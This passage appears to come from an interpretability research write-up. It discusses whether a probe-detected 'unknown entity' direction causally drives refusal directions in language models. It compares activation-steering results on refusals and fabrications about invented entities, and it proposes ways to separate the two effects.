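where k sets the strength of the connection. Adding α units along u before this layer then adds kα units along r, even if u and r are perpendicular. Adding u after the layer does nothing to refusal, while adding r works in either place. The detector and the control would be different directions, but the first would still be a cause of the second.

This would fit a detection signal that a probe can read from layer 5 but that only weakly controls refusal at layers 20 to 25. One could test this by adding the mean difference at many depths and checking whether the refusal component rises afterwards. The explanation is incomplete, because Galeone and colleagues' mean difference lowered refusals rather than leaving them unchanged.

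Ardoin and colleagues found the same reversed sign with a much clearer effect. They steered LLaMA3-8B at layer 14 with a smoothed mean difference, computed at the end of the prompt from questions about celebrities. Pushing towards the average state for real entities reduced fabrication about invented ones in categories other than celebrities, and moderate steering mostly left answers about real entities intact. For example, the steered model denied that "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder" exists. In Che and Li's swaps, by contrast, pushing towards the unknown-entity side raised refusals.

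The token position may explain the difference. Che and Li worked at the end of the name, where the state may mainly reflect how familiar the name is. By the end of the prompt, the state may also reflect the coming reply. If the model usually fabricates when the entity is fake, the average state for fake entities will partly represent an upcoming fabrication, and pushing towards that average will produce more fabrications. Researchers could separate the effect of a fake name from that of an upcoming fabrication by comparing refusals with fabrications on questions about fake entities only. At a fabrication rate of 70%, Galeone and colleagues' 100 fake entities would supply about 30 refusals and 70 fabrications, enough for a first attempt.
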